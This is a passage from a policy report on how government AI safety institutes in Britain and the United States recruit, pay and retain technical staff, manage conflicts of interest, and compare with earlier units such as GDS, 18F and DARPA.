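A mid-career researcher in the middle of AISI's Level 5 earns £110,000 a year, £205,000 less than the middle of Anthropic's range in June 2026, which was £315,000. Closing that gap for 100 staff would cost £20.5 million a year, or 31 per cent of AISI's £66 million annual funding. With Anthropic's earlier range, the gap is £150,000, and closing it would cost £15 million a year, or 23 per cent of the funding.

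This rough estimate exaggerates the cost by assuming that all 100 people are mid-career researchers with an offer from one of the best-paying employers in the field. But it leaves out the shares Anthropic offers staff and the payroll taxes AISI would owe on higher salaries, both of which would add to the cost. AISI's pension contribution of £17,900 narrows the gap only by the amount it exceeds Anthropic's contribution.

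A national government could easily afford £20.5 million, but AISI would need a larger budget or deep cuts to its other work. Ministers would also have to defend paying a hundred officials far more than the Prime Minister earns. The US center could afford even less. Raising ten people's salaries from the federal pay ceiling to $350,000, the middle of METR's research range, would cost about $1.5 million a year, or 15 per cent of the $10 million budget that ABC News reported.

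### Why some people accept less

Governments do not have to match private salaries in full, because some people will take less money for work they value more. A candidate joins if:

public pay + the value placed on mission, influence and access ≥ the private offer

The researcher in the example would have to value these things at £205,000 a year or more before tax. At British tax rates, the difference in take-home pay would be roughly half that. A researcher choosing between AISI and the Turing Institute's security posts would not need this motive, because AISI pays more. The second term can also be negative, since someone who thinks the most useful safety work happens inside AI companies would need extra pay to join a government.

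The best evidence that these motives matter is how many technical staff AISI has hired at these salaries. According to its job adverts, the staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anyone who turned down a much higher offer to join evidently valued something about the job more than the extra pay, but AISI does not say how many of its staff had such offers.

AISI stresses influence and access when recruiting. It offers applicants a direct role in how governments handle frontier AI, work with the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and freedom to publish without pressure to ship a product. It also advertises access to unreleased models. The team advertising in June could study the reasoning traces, or written working, of models from several rival labs, whereas a company's researchers would normally have such access only to their own company's models. People may join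 for reasons other than those AISI advertises. Geoffrey Irving says on the careers page that he found it "extremely motivating" to do technical work alongside policy experts and civil servants.

American officials are less confident that such attractions are enough. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that it is hard to recruit people into government, and harder still to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more elsewhere. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reported that he wanted to attract talented people for "tours of duty". A short tour limits how much pay an expert gives up. In the British example, the researcher would give up £410,000 before tax over two years at AISI, and millions over a whole career.

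Salvador and colleagues offer some evidence of interest in short tours in government. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that plans to place 1,000 technologists at a time in agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. But expressions of interest are not binding, and the programme covers many kinds of technical work, so the number is weak evidence of interest among frontier AI researchers.

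They also argue that top AI researchers often choose an employer for its mission, ideology and start-up feel, and that federal agencies have a poor reputation as places to work. In one government survey they cite, only 47 per cent of federal employees said their workplace meaningfully recognised differences in performance. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes the center as "a startup within government", which suggests its managers are trying to overcome that reputation.

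Their mission does not give governments an advantage over every private employer. Anthropic also advertises for people who care about the effects of AI, and METR says its work benefits civilisation. A researcher who wants to test frontier models in the public interest can earn at least $250,000 doing so at METR. To attract that person, a government has to offer closeness to policymakers, or access to models and classified information that METR cannot get.

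### Whom the salaries attract and whom they lose

AISI's salaries suit early-career researchers, whose private-sector offers are often modest, and academics, who may get a pay rise. They also suit people who already have savings, perhaps from an earlier job at an AI company, and people worried enough about AI to accept a large pay cut.

AISI's salaries are least attractive to the experienced researchers whom companies want most, because its pay scale stops at £145,000 while private offers keep rising with seniority. This may be one reason research directors are among the hardest people for AISI to find. People who support a family or have a large mortgage may also be unable to take the pay cut, however much they care about the work.

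The institutes are also likely to lose engineers with general skills. METR's advert for a cloud engineer lists familiarity with AI safety only as a bonus, so a suitable candidate might have no special interest in the subject and could work for almost any technology company. AISI needs such engineers to run its tests, but the mission may matter little to many of them. Joining the US center may also be costly for recruits from AI companies, because federal ethics rules can require them to sell their shares.

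Choosing people partly by motive could also affect how a regulator behaves. Staff who accepted lower pay because they fear advanced AI may work harder than people paid the market rate, but a company that disliked their findings could accuse them of bias.

### Pay and the absolute claim

AISI hired more than 100 people while paying mid-career researchers about a third of what Anthropic advertised in the same city. The allowance also shows that a government can roughly double a researcher's base salary. Both facts count against the claim that low pay makes it impossible for governments to hire experts, at least for a specialist team of AISI's size.

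The evidence is weaker for senior researchers and general engineers, because neither institute appears to publish how many candidates refuse its offers over salary. Rep. Sara Jacobs, who introduced a bill to modernise federal hiring of AI experts, said that competition from companies was "leaving critical roles unfilled" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025). A count of offers refused over salary, broken down by job, would show how much pay contributes to these vacancies.

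The US center is in a weaker position than AISI because its ordinary salary ceiling is lower than the bottom of METR's range for researchers. But Congress controls federal pay. It has already let NIST exceed the usual limits for 15 people and could do the same for 100.

Pay gives more support to the comparative claim. METR can pay a researcher more than twice the US center's maximum salary, and a licensed private regulator could offer similar salaries if its fees covered them. But regulators competing on cost would have a reason to spend less on staff. They would also compete for researchers against the companies that paid their fees.

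## Keeping staff and managing conflicts of interest

Some of AISI's staff describe their time there as a "tour of duty", and many turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to join, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Such staff expect to leave, so an institute that relies on them has to keep recruiting to stay the same size. It also has to deal with the interests they bring from AI companies and the jobs they take next.

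### Who has left

The AI Security Institute publishes the size of its technical staff, but its profile and careers page give neither a turnover rate nor an average length of service. Its contracts give only a rough idea of how long people stay. Besides the two-year exceptional appointments, some people join on secondments or consulting contracts. The institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for researchers who could work on controlling future AI agents, lists salaries but no contract length.

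The named departures are mostly senior. By November 2026 the AI Security Institute described two of its three early research directors, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, as former staff. The third, Chris Summerfield, was still in post that summer. Jade Leung gave up her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes the change to personal circumstances. She remains involved as vice-chair, so the institute keeps some of her knowledge, and she also has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

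Irving stayed a little over two years, then co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems safe when they are much more capable than people. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, from AISI's alignment team, founded it with him, and more researchers from the team are joining them. That team had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million research programme. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, which would be at least two-fifths the number of AISI's technical staff.

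Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company, where they would have had better access to models. They chose independence partly because, if they find that the problem is very hard, "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also feared that a company would draw them into urgent work on its current approach. They do not explain why they could not continue in government, but money for research may be one reason. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports funding worth about £120 million, nearly twice AISI's total annual funding. Resolution also promises pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities.

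Freedom to speak may be another. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that produces a podcast on AI, that the right time to slow AI development was "now". A serving official would struggle to say that in public unless ministers agreed.

His interviewer, Tom Reed, is a former colleague who worked mainly on pre-deployment testing at AISI before moving to the think tank GovAI and later to 80,000 Hours. None of these people went straight from AISI to an AI company. But they are easy to trace because they founded an organisation or host a podcast, and an engineer who moved quietly to OpenAI would attract much less attention.

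Chris Fall resigned as director of the US center after three months, Stanciuc reported in July 2026 (*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Neither his resignation nor the four-year limit on the appointments of the center's engineers is much evidence of how long they stay.

### The arithmetic of a stable team

When a team's size is steady, the number of people joining each year equals the number leaving, and a simple formula links its size to how long they stay:

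headcount = hires per year × average stay in years

An institute that hires 50 people a year and keeps them for an average of two years can sustain a team of 100. If the average stay falls to one year, the institute must hire 100 people a year to stay that size, or its team will shrink to 50. The last column below assumes that everyone stays for exactly the average time and that new staff arrive evenly through the year.

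| Average stay | Team sustained by 50 hires a year | Hires a year needed for a team of 100 | Share of the team in their first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 18 months | 75 | 67 | 33% |
| 2 years | 100 | 50 | 25% |
| 3 years | 150 | 33 | 17% |
| 4 years | 200 | 25 | 13% |

Short stays leave an institute with less experience as well as fewer staff. If recruits take six months to become fully useful, a team with one-year stays always has half its members still learning the job. Experienced staff must also interview and train replacements, which leaves them less time to test models.

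AISI took about two and a half years to build its technical staff of more than 100, a net gain of roughly 40 people a year. If staff each stayed two years, a team of 100 would lose 50 people a year, and AISI would need to hire more people each year to stay the same size than it has so far added in an average year.

The Civil Service Commission's records allow a similar estimate for AISI's well-paid temporary staff. AISI made 15 such appointments between April and September 2025. At that pace it would make 30 a year, enough to sustain about 60 of these staff if everyone served the full two years and nobody stayed longer. Those six months may not be typical. All 15 terms will end between April and September 2027, and the number of people who stay on will be a useful measure of retention. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to its page on the government's website, so that department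 will presumably have to request any extensions.

The formula also shows how quickly a hiring freeze shrinks a staff. The US center stopped hiring in 2026. If its staff each stay for two years and their start dates are evenly spread, it will lose half of them within a year of the freeze, or a quarter if they each stay for four years.

### What leaves with a researcher

Some knowledge stays behind when a researcher leaves. AISI keeps its test questions, results and code, including Inspect. Its red team has an algorithm that sends a chatbot thousands of automated prompts, and a successor can run it on the next model.

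Judgement about what to test is much harder to hand over. Resolution's founders write that, in research generally, people learn through long experience and close mentoring which experiments are worth running, and that AI models are not yet as good at this as the best researchers. An experienced evaluator may also know which odd result in an earlier model came from a faulty test, and whom to call at a company when a safeguard fails. If the evaluator had security clearance, the replacement may have to wait for clearance before reading the same material.

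Colleagues often leave together, as members of AISI's alignment team did, but the formula is based on departures spread evenly over time. If ten people leave over the course of a year, the remaining staff can train each new arrival, but if all ten leave one team in the same month, there may be nobody left who remembers why the team designed its experiments as it did.

Turnover also has some benefits. Knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly, so a researcher who left a company three years ago may know little about how it trains models now. New recruits can bring current methods, provided enough people stay to teach them how the institute works. Some public bodies set fixed terms for this reason.

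### Movement between institutes and AI companies

People who have built advanced models know from experience how safeguards fail. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his team at DeepMind had trained a chatbot, Sparrow, to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they later trained it to write poetry, it still gave acceptable factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. An evaluator who had seen this would know to test a safeguard with many kinds of request, including some its designers had not considered.

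Shared experience may also help officials and companies trust each other. AISI tells developers about the weaknesses it finds, and Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix them and report back. A company is more likely to reveal an unfinished safeguard to testers who will understand it. Staff who leave AISI for a company could take AISI's testing methods with them, which might improve the company's safety work.

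The same movement of staff between government and AI companies can lead to regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. An official who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to go easy on its models. Officials who used to work for a company may also share its assumptions about, for example, which risks are serious, without noticing. Even an impartial official will leave with valuable knowledge, because AISI sees the weaknesses of several rival companies' unreleased models. If its researchers regularly moved to one of those companies, the others might share less with AISI.

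AISI's published work shows little sign of capture. The Star reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. However, AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone softened a finding. Companies also have less reason to influence AISI, which cannot punish them, than a regulator that could fine them or block a release.

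### Rules on shares, recusal and later jobs

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI. He told the New York Times that the decision was "expensive" and not trivial for someone with a mortgage. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it seemed likely to reach $900 billion. A £10,000 investment that kept pace with that valuation would have grown to £2.25 million, although new share issues usually dilute early holdings.

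Requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies removes the financial conflict but may discourage people who have most of their savings in those shares from taking the job. The usual alternative is recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect the company concerned. It works best when those decisions are a small part of the job. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a head of testing who could not discuss one of them would miss a large share of AISI's work. Recusal is more practical for a junior engineer, whom a manager can assign to other models.

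British civil servants must declare shareholdings that could conflict with their duties, and their department can instruct them to sell them. For up to two years after leaving, they may need permission to take certain outside jobs. The government can attach conditions, such as a waiting period or a temporary ban on lobbying.

American rules carry criminal penalties. With some exceptions for small holdings, federal employees may not take part in a specific matter that directly affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. After they leave, they may never represent a company before the government on a specific case, such as a contract, that they worked on substantially. They can still join the company and do other work for it. The rules therefore do more to limit lobbying than to keep skilled staff in government, and neither country has a general ban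 on evaluators going to work for a developer whose models they tested.

Longer bans would protect better against capture but make recruitment harder. A researcher who served a two-year appointment and then had to avoid the whole industry for another two years would give up four years of private-sector pay. Few people outside universities and nonprofits would accept those terms.

### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

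A dispute in September 2026 tested how much people trust recusal. It concerned the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, much of it related to AI, and its founding chair, Matt Clifford. Clifford had also written the government's AI strategy and advised the Prime Minister on AI until 2025, but he was not on AISI's staff.

Officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). They assessed whether he could remain ARIA's chair, and in August they agreed conditions with the department's most senior official. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would stop the company from gaining an advantage from information he obtained at ARIA.

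Anthropic's appointment of Clifford as managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September. He would handle its relations with governments outside North America. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked what assessment officials had made and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

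Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, noted that the Guardian had said pressure from senior MPs forced him out, whereas Clifford presented the decision as his own. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported that Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November at the request of the business and science secretary, Jonathan Reynolds. Onwurah called the resignation "right" but said important questions remained.

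The government set stricter terms for those two months. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford also had to raise any public position Anthropic took that might appear to conflict with his duties at ARIA. McDonald said he was confident in these measures and asked officials to consider strengthening the department's procedures. He did not answer Onwurah's most useful question, which was when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to be enough.

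Unlike an evaluator who leaves AISI for a company, Clifford planned to hold both jobs at once. The August conditions may have been adequate as written, but they did not satisfy the committee's chair, and ARIA lost its own chair as a result. AISI depends on companies' willingness to show it unreleased models, so in a similar dispute it could lose access to those models as well as a member of staff.

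### Is retention harder than recruitment?

The evidence does not show that keeping staff is harder than hiring them for most technical posts. AISI could not have grown to more than 100 technical staff if people had left as fast as it hired them. But its early recruits have only recently had time to complete two-year terms, and an organisation can grow despite high turnover if it hires fast enough.

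Retaining research leaders is probably harder. AISI persuaded Irving, Gal and Leung to join when it was new and had little to show them, but none still holds the full-time or research post that made them central to its early work. After each departure, AISI must recruit again from a very small pool of candidates. Resolution will recruit from the same pool, and its founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers.

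Governments could offer permanent posts to people who have proved themselves, train deputies before directors leave, and keep former leaders involved part-time, as AISI has done with Leung. A regulator would gain even more than AISI from longer stays. To maintain a staff of 300 specialists, it would need to recruit 150 people a year if they stayed for two years, but only 60 if they stayed for five.

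Licensed private regulators could offer permanent jobs and higher pay from the start, which would probably help them keep people longer. They would still lose staff to AI companies, which offer shares that even Resolution says it will not match. Civil service rules on later jobs would not cover the regulators' employees, so the government would have to write equivalent restrictions into each licence.

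## Earlier models: government digital services and DARPA programme managers

Governments recruited technologists for short terms long before the first AI safety institute opened. Britain set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011, and the United States followed in 2014 with the US Digital Service (USDS) and 18F. All three brought software engineers and designers into government to improve online services. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has relied on temporary technical managers for decades. These bodies have existed long enough to show how such teams fare after their founders leave or the government changes.

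### Britain's Government Digital Service

The Government Digital Service (GDS) started in the Cabinet Office with strong support from a senior minister, Francis Maude. Its best-known product is GOV.UK, a single website that replaced hundreds of separate government sites. Other departments needed GDS's approval for much of their spending on technology.

According to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, these spending controls saved £365 million in 2012–13, £91 million in 2013–14, £391 million in 2014–15 and £339 million in 2015–16. Government auditors checked the figures, though the 2012–13 figure also includes savings from redesigned services. The National Audit Office's *Digital Transformation in Government* (2017) puts GDS's budget for 2016–17 at £150 million, less than half the savings reported for 2015–16. But such savings are hard to measure because they depend on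 what departments would otherwise have spent.

The spending controls are the closest any of the digital units came to regulation. GDS staff examined plans from organisations that wanted permission to go ahead, much as a regulator might examine an AI developer's safety plan. GovTech Review's *UK's GDS gets mixed review in government audit* reported that requests for £1 million or less took up 47 per cent of the time GDS spent on the controls in 2015–16 but produced only 1 per cent of the savings. A regulator with few experts would need to let minor cases through with little or no review.

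GDS had mixed success with services too. In 2012 it picked 25 to redesign as examples for the rest of government, but by 2015 it had found that the benefits outweighed the costs for only 12. The National Audit Office concluded that GDS had reshaped the government's approach to technology but had found it difficult to redefine its role as it grew.

GDS survived the departure of its founders and a change of the party in power. Maude and GDS's first director both left in 2015, but the government still gave it £455 million for the next four years. In January 2025 a Labour government enlarged GDS by merging it with other central digital teams.

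### The US Digital Service and 18F

The US Digital Service (USDS) grew out of the failed 2013 launch of HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website. The Obama administration put it in the White House budget office, which gave it the standing to step in when an important project was failing. Recruits joined for what USDS's *2016 Report to Congress* calls "term-limited tours of duty" and worked alongside permanent civil servants in the agencies.

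USDS (2016) explained how it had sped up hiring. Its recruiters approached people in the technology industry, including some who were not looking for a job. Panels of engineers, designers and product managers then assessed candidates in their own fields. Between late 2015 and the third quarter of 2016, the time from application to conditional offer fell from 55 working days to 34, and the time for security vetting fell from 67 days to 20. The whole process still took about ten weeks, but USDS had hired 196 specialists by September 2016 and was ahead of schedule.

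Three years later, Clark and Hadfield wrote that few people with technical expertise joined public agencies. USDS had already recruited about 200 such people, although their expertise was in software and design rather than machine learning.

18F was part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government, and it charged other agencies by the hour for its work. The GSA inspector general's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016) found that it grew from 33 people in April 2014 to 201 in March 2016 by using special authorities that bypass competitive hiring. Nearly all its staff had temporary appointments, mostly for two years with an option of two more, and about 80 per cent were in the top two grades of the ordinary federal pay scale. With these authorities, 18F took two years to reach the size that AISI had in 2026.

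18F's finances were much weaker. It lost $31.66 million between its launch and June 2016, and its staff spent 52 per cent of their time on activities that no client paid for. Some managers thought the losses were worthwhile. One GSA official asked colleagues whether the head of the agency would mind losing more than $2.5 million to bring another 100 good people into government.

18F was also careless about rules. On 50 projects, staff logged billable hours before the agreement with the client was final, although GSA's lawyers had warned 18F at least 22 times not to. The employee in charge of agreements replied that each one took 35 to 65 days and that clients often needed help immediately. A later audit, GSA OIG (2017), found that 18F "routinely disregarded and circumvented" basic security policies.

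In a 2016 survey by GAO, Congress's audit office, 23 of the 26 agency project managers who rated 18F were satisfied with its work, as were all nine who rated USDS. Some projects also had measurable results. In 2016 the Defense Department's branch of USDS invited outside hackers to look for flaws in the department's public websites. The hackers found 138 flaws that earlier tests had missed, and the project cost $150,000 in total. The department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million.

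Other figures are harder to check because they come from USDS itself. Its *2024 Impact Report* (2024) credits USDS's work with a 53 per cent rise in customer satisfaction at the Social Security Administration. USDS also projected that the agency would save $285 million on infrastructure over five years. USDS recruited more than 700 specialists in the decade to 2024, by which time agencies were asking for more help than it could give.

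### The loss of political support in 2025

*Learning From the Legacy of 18F* (Eaves and Hartley, 2025) argues that 18F did well under supportive leaders and became vulnerable when that support weakened. Hartley co-founded 18F, so she is not a neutral source, but the events of 2025 support this part of the argument.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump renamed USDS the US DOGE Service and housed his cost-cutting programme, the Department of Government Efficiency, in it. He could do this by executive order because USDS had no statute of its own, as GAO's *DOGE Information on Personnel and Ethics Activities* (2026) notes. Fortune (2025) reported that a designer lost her job on 14 February along with a third of her colleagues, and that 21 more people resigned in protest later that month.

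The older part of the organisation survived but shrank. It had about 70 staff in January 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (2026), and was still recruiting people for two-year terms and working on projects such as online passport renewal.

GSA closed 18F in March 2025, calling it "non-critical". Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025) reported that the closure affected about 85 people. A year earlier, GSA had celebrated 18F's tenth anniversary and its 455 completed projects.

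The American units were able to recruit experts, but then lost most of their expertise because of political decisions. AISI and the US center face the same risk because neither had its own statute in mid-2026.

### The US Tech Force

In 2025 the Trump administration pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of federal jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). That December, the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched the US Tech Force to recruit technologists again. Its first 1,000 recruits were to be mostly early in their careers.

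USDS and 18F kept their own teams and sent them to help agencies. Agencies would instead hire Tech Force recruits directly, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). OPM advertises the jobs, tests applicants and gives agencies a list of those who pass. The agencies choose from the list and pay the salaries. They can use Schedule A, a hiring authority that lets them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates.

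Tech Force recruits earn $150,000 to $200,000, while an older federal programme for early-career technologists, the US Digital Corps, starts them at $86,000. Even the lowest Tech Force salary is well above the bottom of the US center's range for technical staff. The government can evidently pay young technologists well by placing them in a grade normally meant for experienced staff, though one person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that this might affect the morale of the recruits' new colleagues.

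In December 2025, OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that all 1,000 Tech Force recruits might be in place as early as the end of March. By May 2026, agencies had hired 180 to 200 recruits, but only ten had started work. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that the number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by 17 November, half the original goal.

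Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, told agencies on 2 June that they could immediately hire from Tech Force lists with 911 entries, including 431 for software engineers. Some people may have been on more than one list, but there were clearly far more qualified candidates than recruits at work, so a lack of candidates does not explain the delay. An Energy Department official blamed slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs a programme at GSA, wrote in a post that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, after which GSA temporarily put him on leave.

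The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* had warned that this division of labour could cause trouble. Under the older Presidential Management Fellows programme, OPM also selected finalists and left agencies to hire them, and on average half of the finalists never got a federal job. AISI avoids this problem because it assesses candidates for its own teams.

The Tech Force would also need changes before it could supply staff to an AI regulator. Its main purpose is to modernise the government's own systems, and LawAI notes that its list of projects does not explicitly include evaluating AI models. Technology companies lend it managers, who may keep deferred pay such as unvested shares. OPM's named partners include OpenAI, Meta and xAI. A manager who holds OpenAI shares would have a serious conflict of interest when testing OpenAI's models, though perhaps few conflicts when modernising benefit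 payments.

### How DARPA's programme managers work

In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Eisenhower administration created the agency that became DARPA. Today it has about 220 government employees, including roughly 100 programme managers, who run about 250 research programmes. Its budget is around $4 billion a year, an average of some $40 million per manager, which is about four times the US center's annual budget.

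DARPA looks for scientists and engineers who already have an idea for a programme. They usually stay for three to five years, and their identity badges show the date they are due to leave.

Since 1998 Congress has let DARPA hire technical experts outside the normal civil service procedures and pay grades. DARPA can also borrow staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Salvador and colleagues explain that the act lets federal agencies take people on loan from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres and share the cost with the home employer. A separate Pentagon programme brings in people from private companies for limited terms.

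A new manager has to persuade DARPA's leaders to fund their idea. The agency still uses a list of questions from George Heilmeier, its director in the 1970s. To answer them, the manager must explain in plain language what the programme is trying to do, what is new about the approach, who would benefit, what it would cost and how anyone could tell halfway through whether it was working.

DARPA has no laboratories of its own, so once the leaders approve a programme, the manager invites universities and companies to compete for contracts. Several teams may work on the same problem by different methods. The manager visits them, checks their progress against milestones and can move money from a failing team to a more promising one. Outside reviewers give advice, but the manager does not need them to agree, which makes it easier to back an unusual idea. When the manager leaves, a successor has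 little reason to protect a disappointing programme.

The main evidence that the model works is historical. DARPA paid for the computer network that grew into the internet, for early work on stealth aircraft and for research that contributed to mRNA vaccines. People cite these projects because they succeeded, and nobody knows what the same money would have produced under ordinary grant rules. The managers' effect is also hard to separate from that of a large budget and a military customer willing to buy the results.

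DARPA's imitators give some idea of which of its features matter. Congress created a similar agency for homeland security in 2002 and authorised $500 million for its research fund. But the department's leaders kept control of much of the money and favoured short-term needs, so the agency's managers never had the freedom of DARPA's. The energy version, ARPA-E, opened in 2009 with temporary programme directors who did have wide discretion, and it has lasted. However, its budget is much smaller than DARPA's, and it has no equivalent of the armed forces to buy what its researchers invent. The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed to abolish it, but Congress kept funding it. A department can easily copy DARPA's short terms, but it must also give temporary staff real control over money and protect them when projects fail.

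ARIA is Britain's adaptation of DARPA, and the research agency that lost its chair, Matt Clifford, in the dispute over his job at Anthropic. It opened in 2023 with an initial £800 million. Its programme directors also serve for limited periods and choose outside teams to fund. One programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million for research on mathematical guarantees that AI systems are safe. Under the 2022 Act that created it, ARIA is meant to tolerate a high risk of failure, and ministers cannot use regulations to dissolve it during its first ten years, though Parliament could still repeal the Act. USDS and 18F had no such protection, and GSA was able to close 18F with an email.

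### The AI institutes compared

AISI resembles the digital units more closely than it does DARPA, because its own staff do much of the technical work.

| Feature | Digital units | DARPA and ARIA | AISI and the US center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Build and repair public services | Choose and fund research | Test AI models |
| Who does the technical work | Mostly their own staff | Outside researchers | Mostly their own staff |
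| Typical terms | Two years, often renewable, in the American units | Three to five years at DARPA; limited terms at ARIA | Two years for AISI's exceptional appointments; up to four at the US center |
| Special hiring powers | Yes, in the American units | Yes | Class approvals for AISI; direct-hire authority for the US center |
| Individual control of money | Little | Very high | Some at AISI, through research grants |
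| Whose cooperation they need | Other government bodies | Researchers who want funding | AI companies that take part voluntarily |
| Own statute | No | ARIA has one | No |

AISI could ease its shortage of research directors by giving senior recruits more of the freedom that DARPA managers have. A DARPA manager controls a large budget and can pursue an idea that no university or company would fund, which may attract people whom a government salary alone would not. The US center could hardly offer this freedom on its present budget.

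Salvador and colleagues propose copying another Pentagon hiring power, which lets it appoint a limited number of "highly qualified experts" outside normal hiring and pay rules. Under their plan, each federal agency could appoint up to 20 AI experts on similar terms. In many agencies, that would be enough people to lead testing teams but too few to staff them.

### Why a regulator is a harder case

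18F worked only for agencies that invited it, but an AI regulator would have to examine companies that might prefer to keep it out and could afford good lawyers. According to Eaves and Hartley, even 18F met resistance from large contractors that profited from the old way of doing things. Those contractors had far less at stake than an AI company whose new model a regulator might block.

DARPA can also fail often, because one invention as important as the internet outweighs many failed projects. A regulator that approves a dangerous model cannot make up for it by being right about the next ten. It must also treat similar companies alike and give reasons that a court will accept, so it could not let each manager act on hunches. If every new manager could drop a predecessor's approach, companies would face different rules every few years.

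18F's habit of starting work before the paperwork was complete would be especially damaging in a regulator. 18F's clients mostly got useful software, and the main risk was that GSA would not be paid. If a regulator's investigators exceeded their authority, a company could use that to get a fine overturned.

A regulator could still use short terms for some of its staff. Permanent inspectors and lawyers could keep the rules consistent while visiting researchers designed new tests. If a regulator had 300 specialists, of whom 200 stayed for ten years on average and 100 for two, it would need to hire 70 people a year, compared with 150 if everyone stayed for two years. The difficulty would be finding 200 people who wanted a long public-sector career in a field that changes so quickly, which neither DARPA nor the digital units have had to do.

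DARPA's managers supervise outside researchers much as government experts would supervise licensed regulators in a regulatory market, which suggests that a fairly small expert staff can oversee a much larger private effort. But DARPA pays its researchers and can stop their funding, whereas AI companies would pay the regulators.

18F also relied on fees from the organisations it served, and Eaves and Hartley write that having to keep selling its services sometimes stopped it from working on the most important problems. Private regulators would have more secure demand, but they would still compete for clients, which could take up some of their experts' time.

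## Contracted evaluators, grantees and partner organisations

DARPA buys its research from outside. AISI tests models with its own staff, but it also pays companies and nonprofits to build tests, attack safeguards and recruit people for studies, and it gives grants to academics. The US center has much less money and borrows people and knowledge from universities, companies and other parts of the federal government.

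### What AISI buys

AISI began buying evaluations when it was three months old. DSIT hired Pattern Labs, an AI security company since renamed Irregular, for cyber evaluations and advice on safeguards from 1 February 2024 (DSIT, 2024). It awarded the contract without competition and later raised its value by half, from £195,434 to £293,151. In March 2024 it hired the Alan Turing Institute's trading company for red-teaming with human experts, again without competition. DSIT explained in *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* that no other supplier could do the work "owing to technical reasons". AISI was still small in May 2024, when it put its technical team at just over 30 researchers.

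Its later contracts were often much larger.

| Supplier | Work for AISI | Dates | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs | Cyber evaluation and safeguards advice | February to April 2024 | £293,151 |
| Turing Innovations | Red-teaming with human experts | From March 2024 | £160,750 |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside evaluations | October 2024 to March 2025 | £2.3 million |
| Faculty | Mapping how attackers could get past safeguards | November 2024 to March 2025 | £298,630 |
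| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities | From July 2025 | £5 million |
| Prolific | Recruiting people for studies | From August 2025 | £5 million |
| RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure | January to July 2026 | £348,959 |

The contract with Smarter Society paid it to administer a fund rather than run a single test. DSIT (2025) said AISI needed outside evaluations to "massively increase" its collection. Faculty, a British AI consultancy, worked with the team that studies safeguards. AISI (2024) wanted a partner to examine selected closed-source systems, whose developers keep the underlying model private, and list possible routes of attack.

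The contract with Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, drew 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized organisations. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the department first estimated the contract's value at £2.5 million but awarded £5 million. DSIT had evidently found more potential suppliers than in early 2024, when it twice hired a supplier without competition. This may be partly because it used an existing government list of AI suppliers for the later contract.

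Prolific runs a platform that recruits paid participants for research. DSIT (2025) asked for people to take part in about 20 "human uplift" studies, which measure how much an AI model helps someone perform a task. The studies would average 200 participants, each working for about four hours, or 16,000 hours in total. DSIT also wanted participants for 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with about 1,000 participants and some with as many as 25,000. No research institute could sensibly employ so many people itself.

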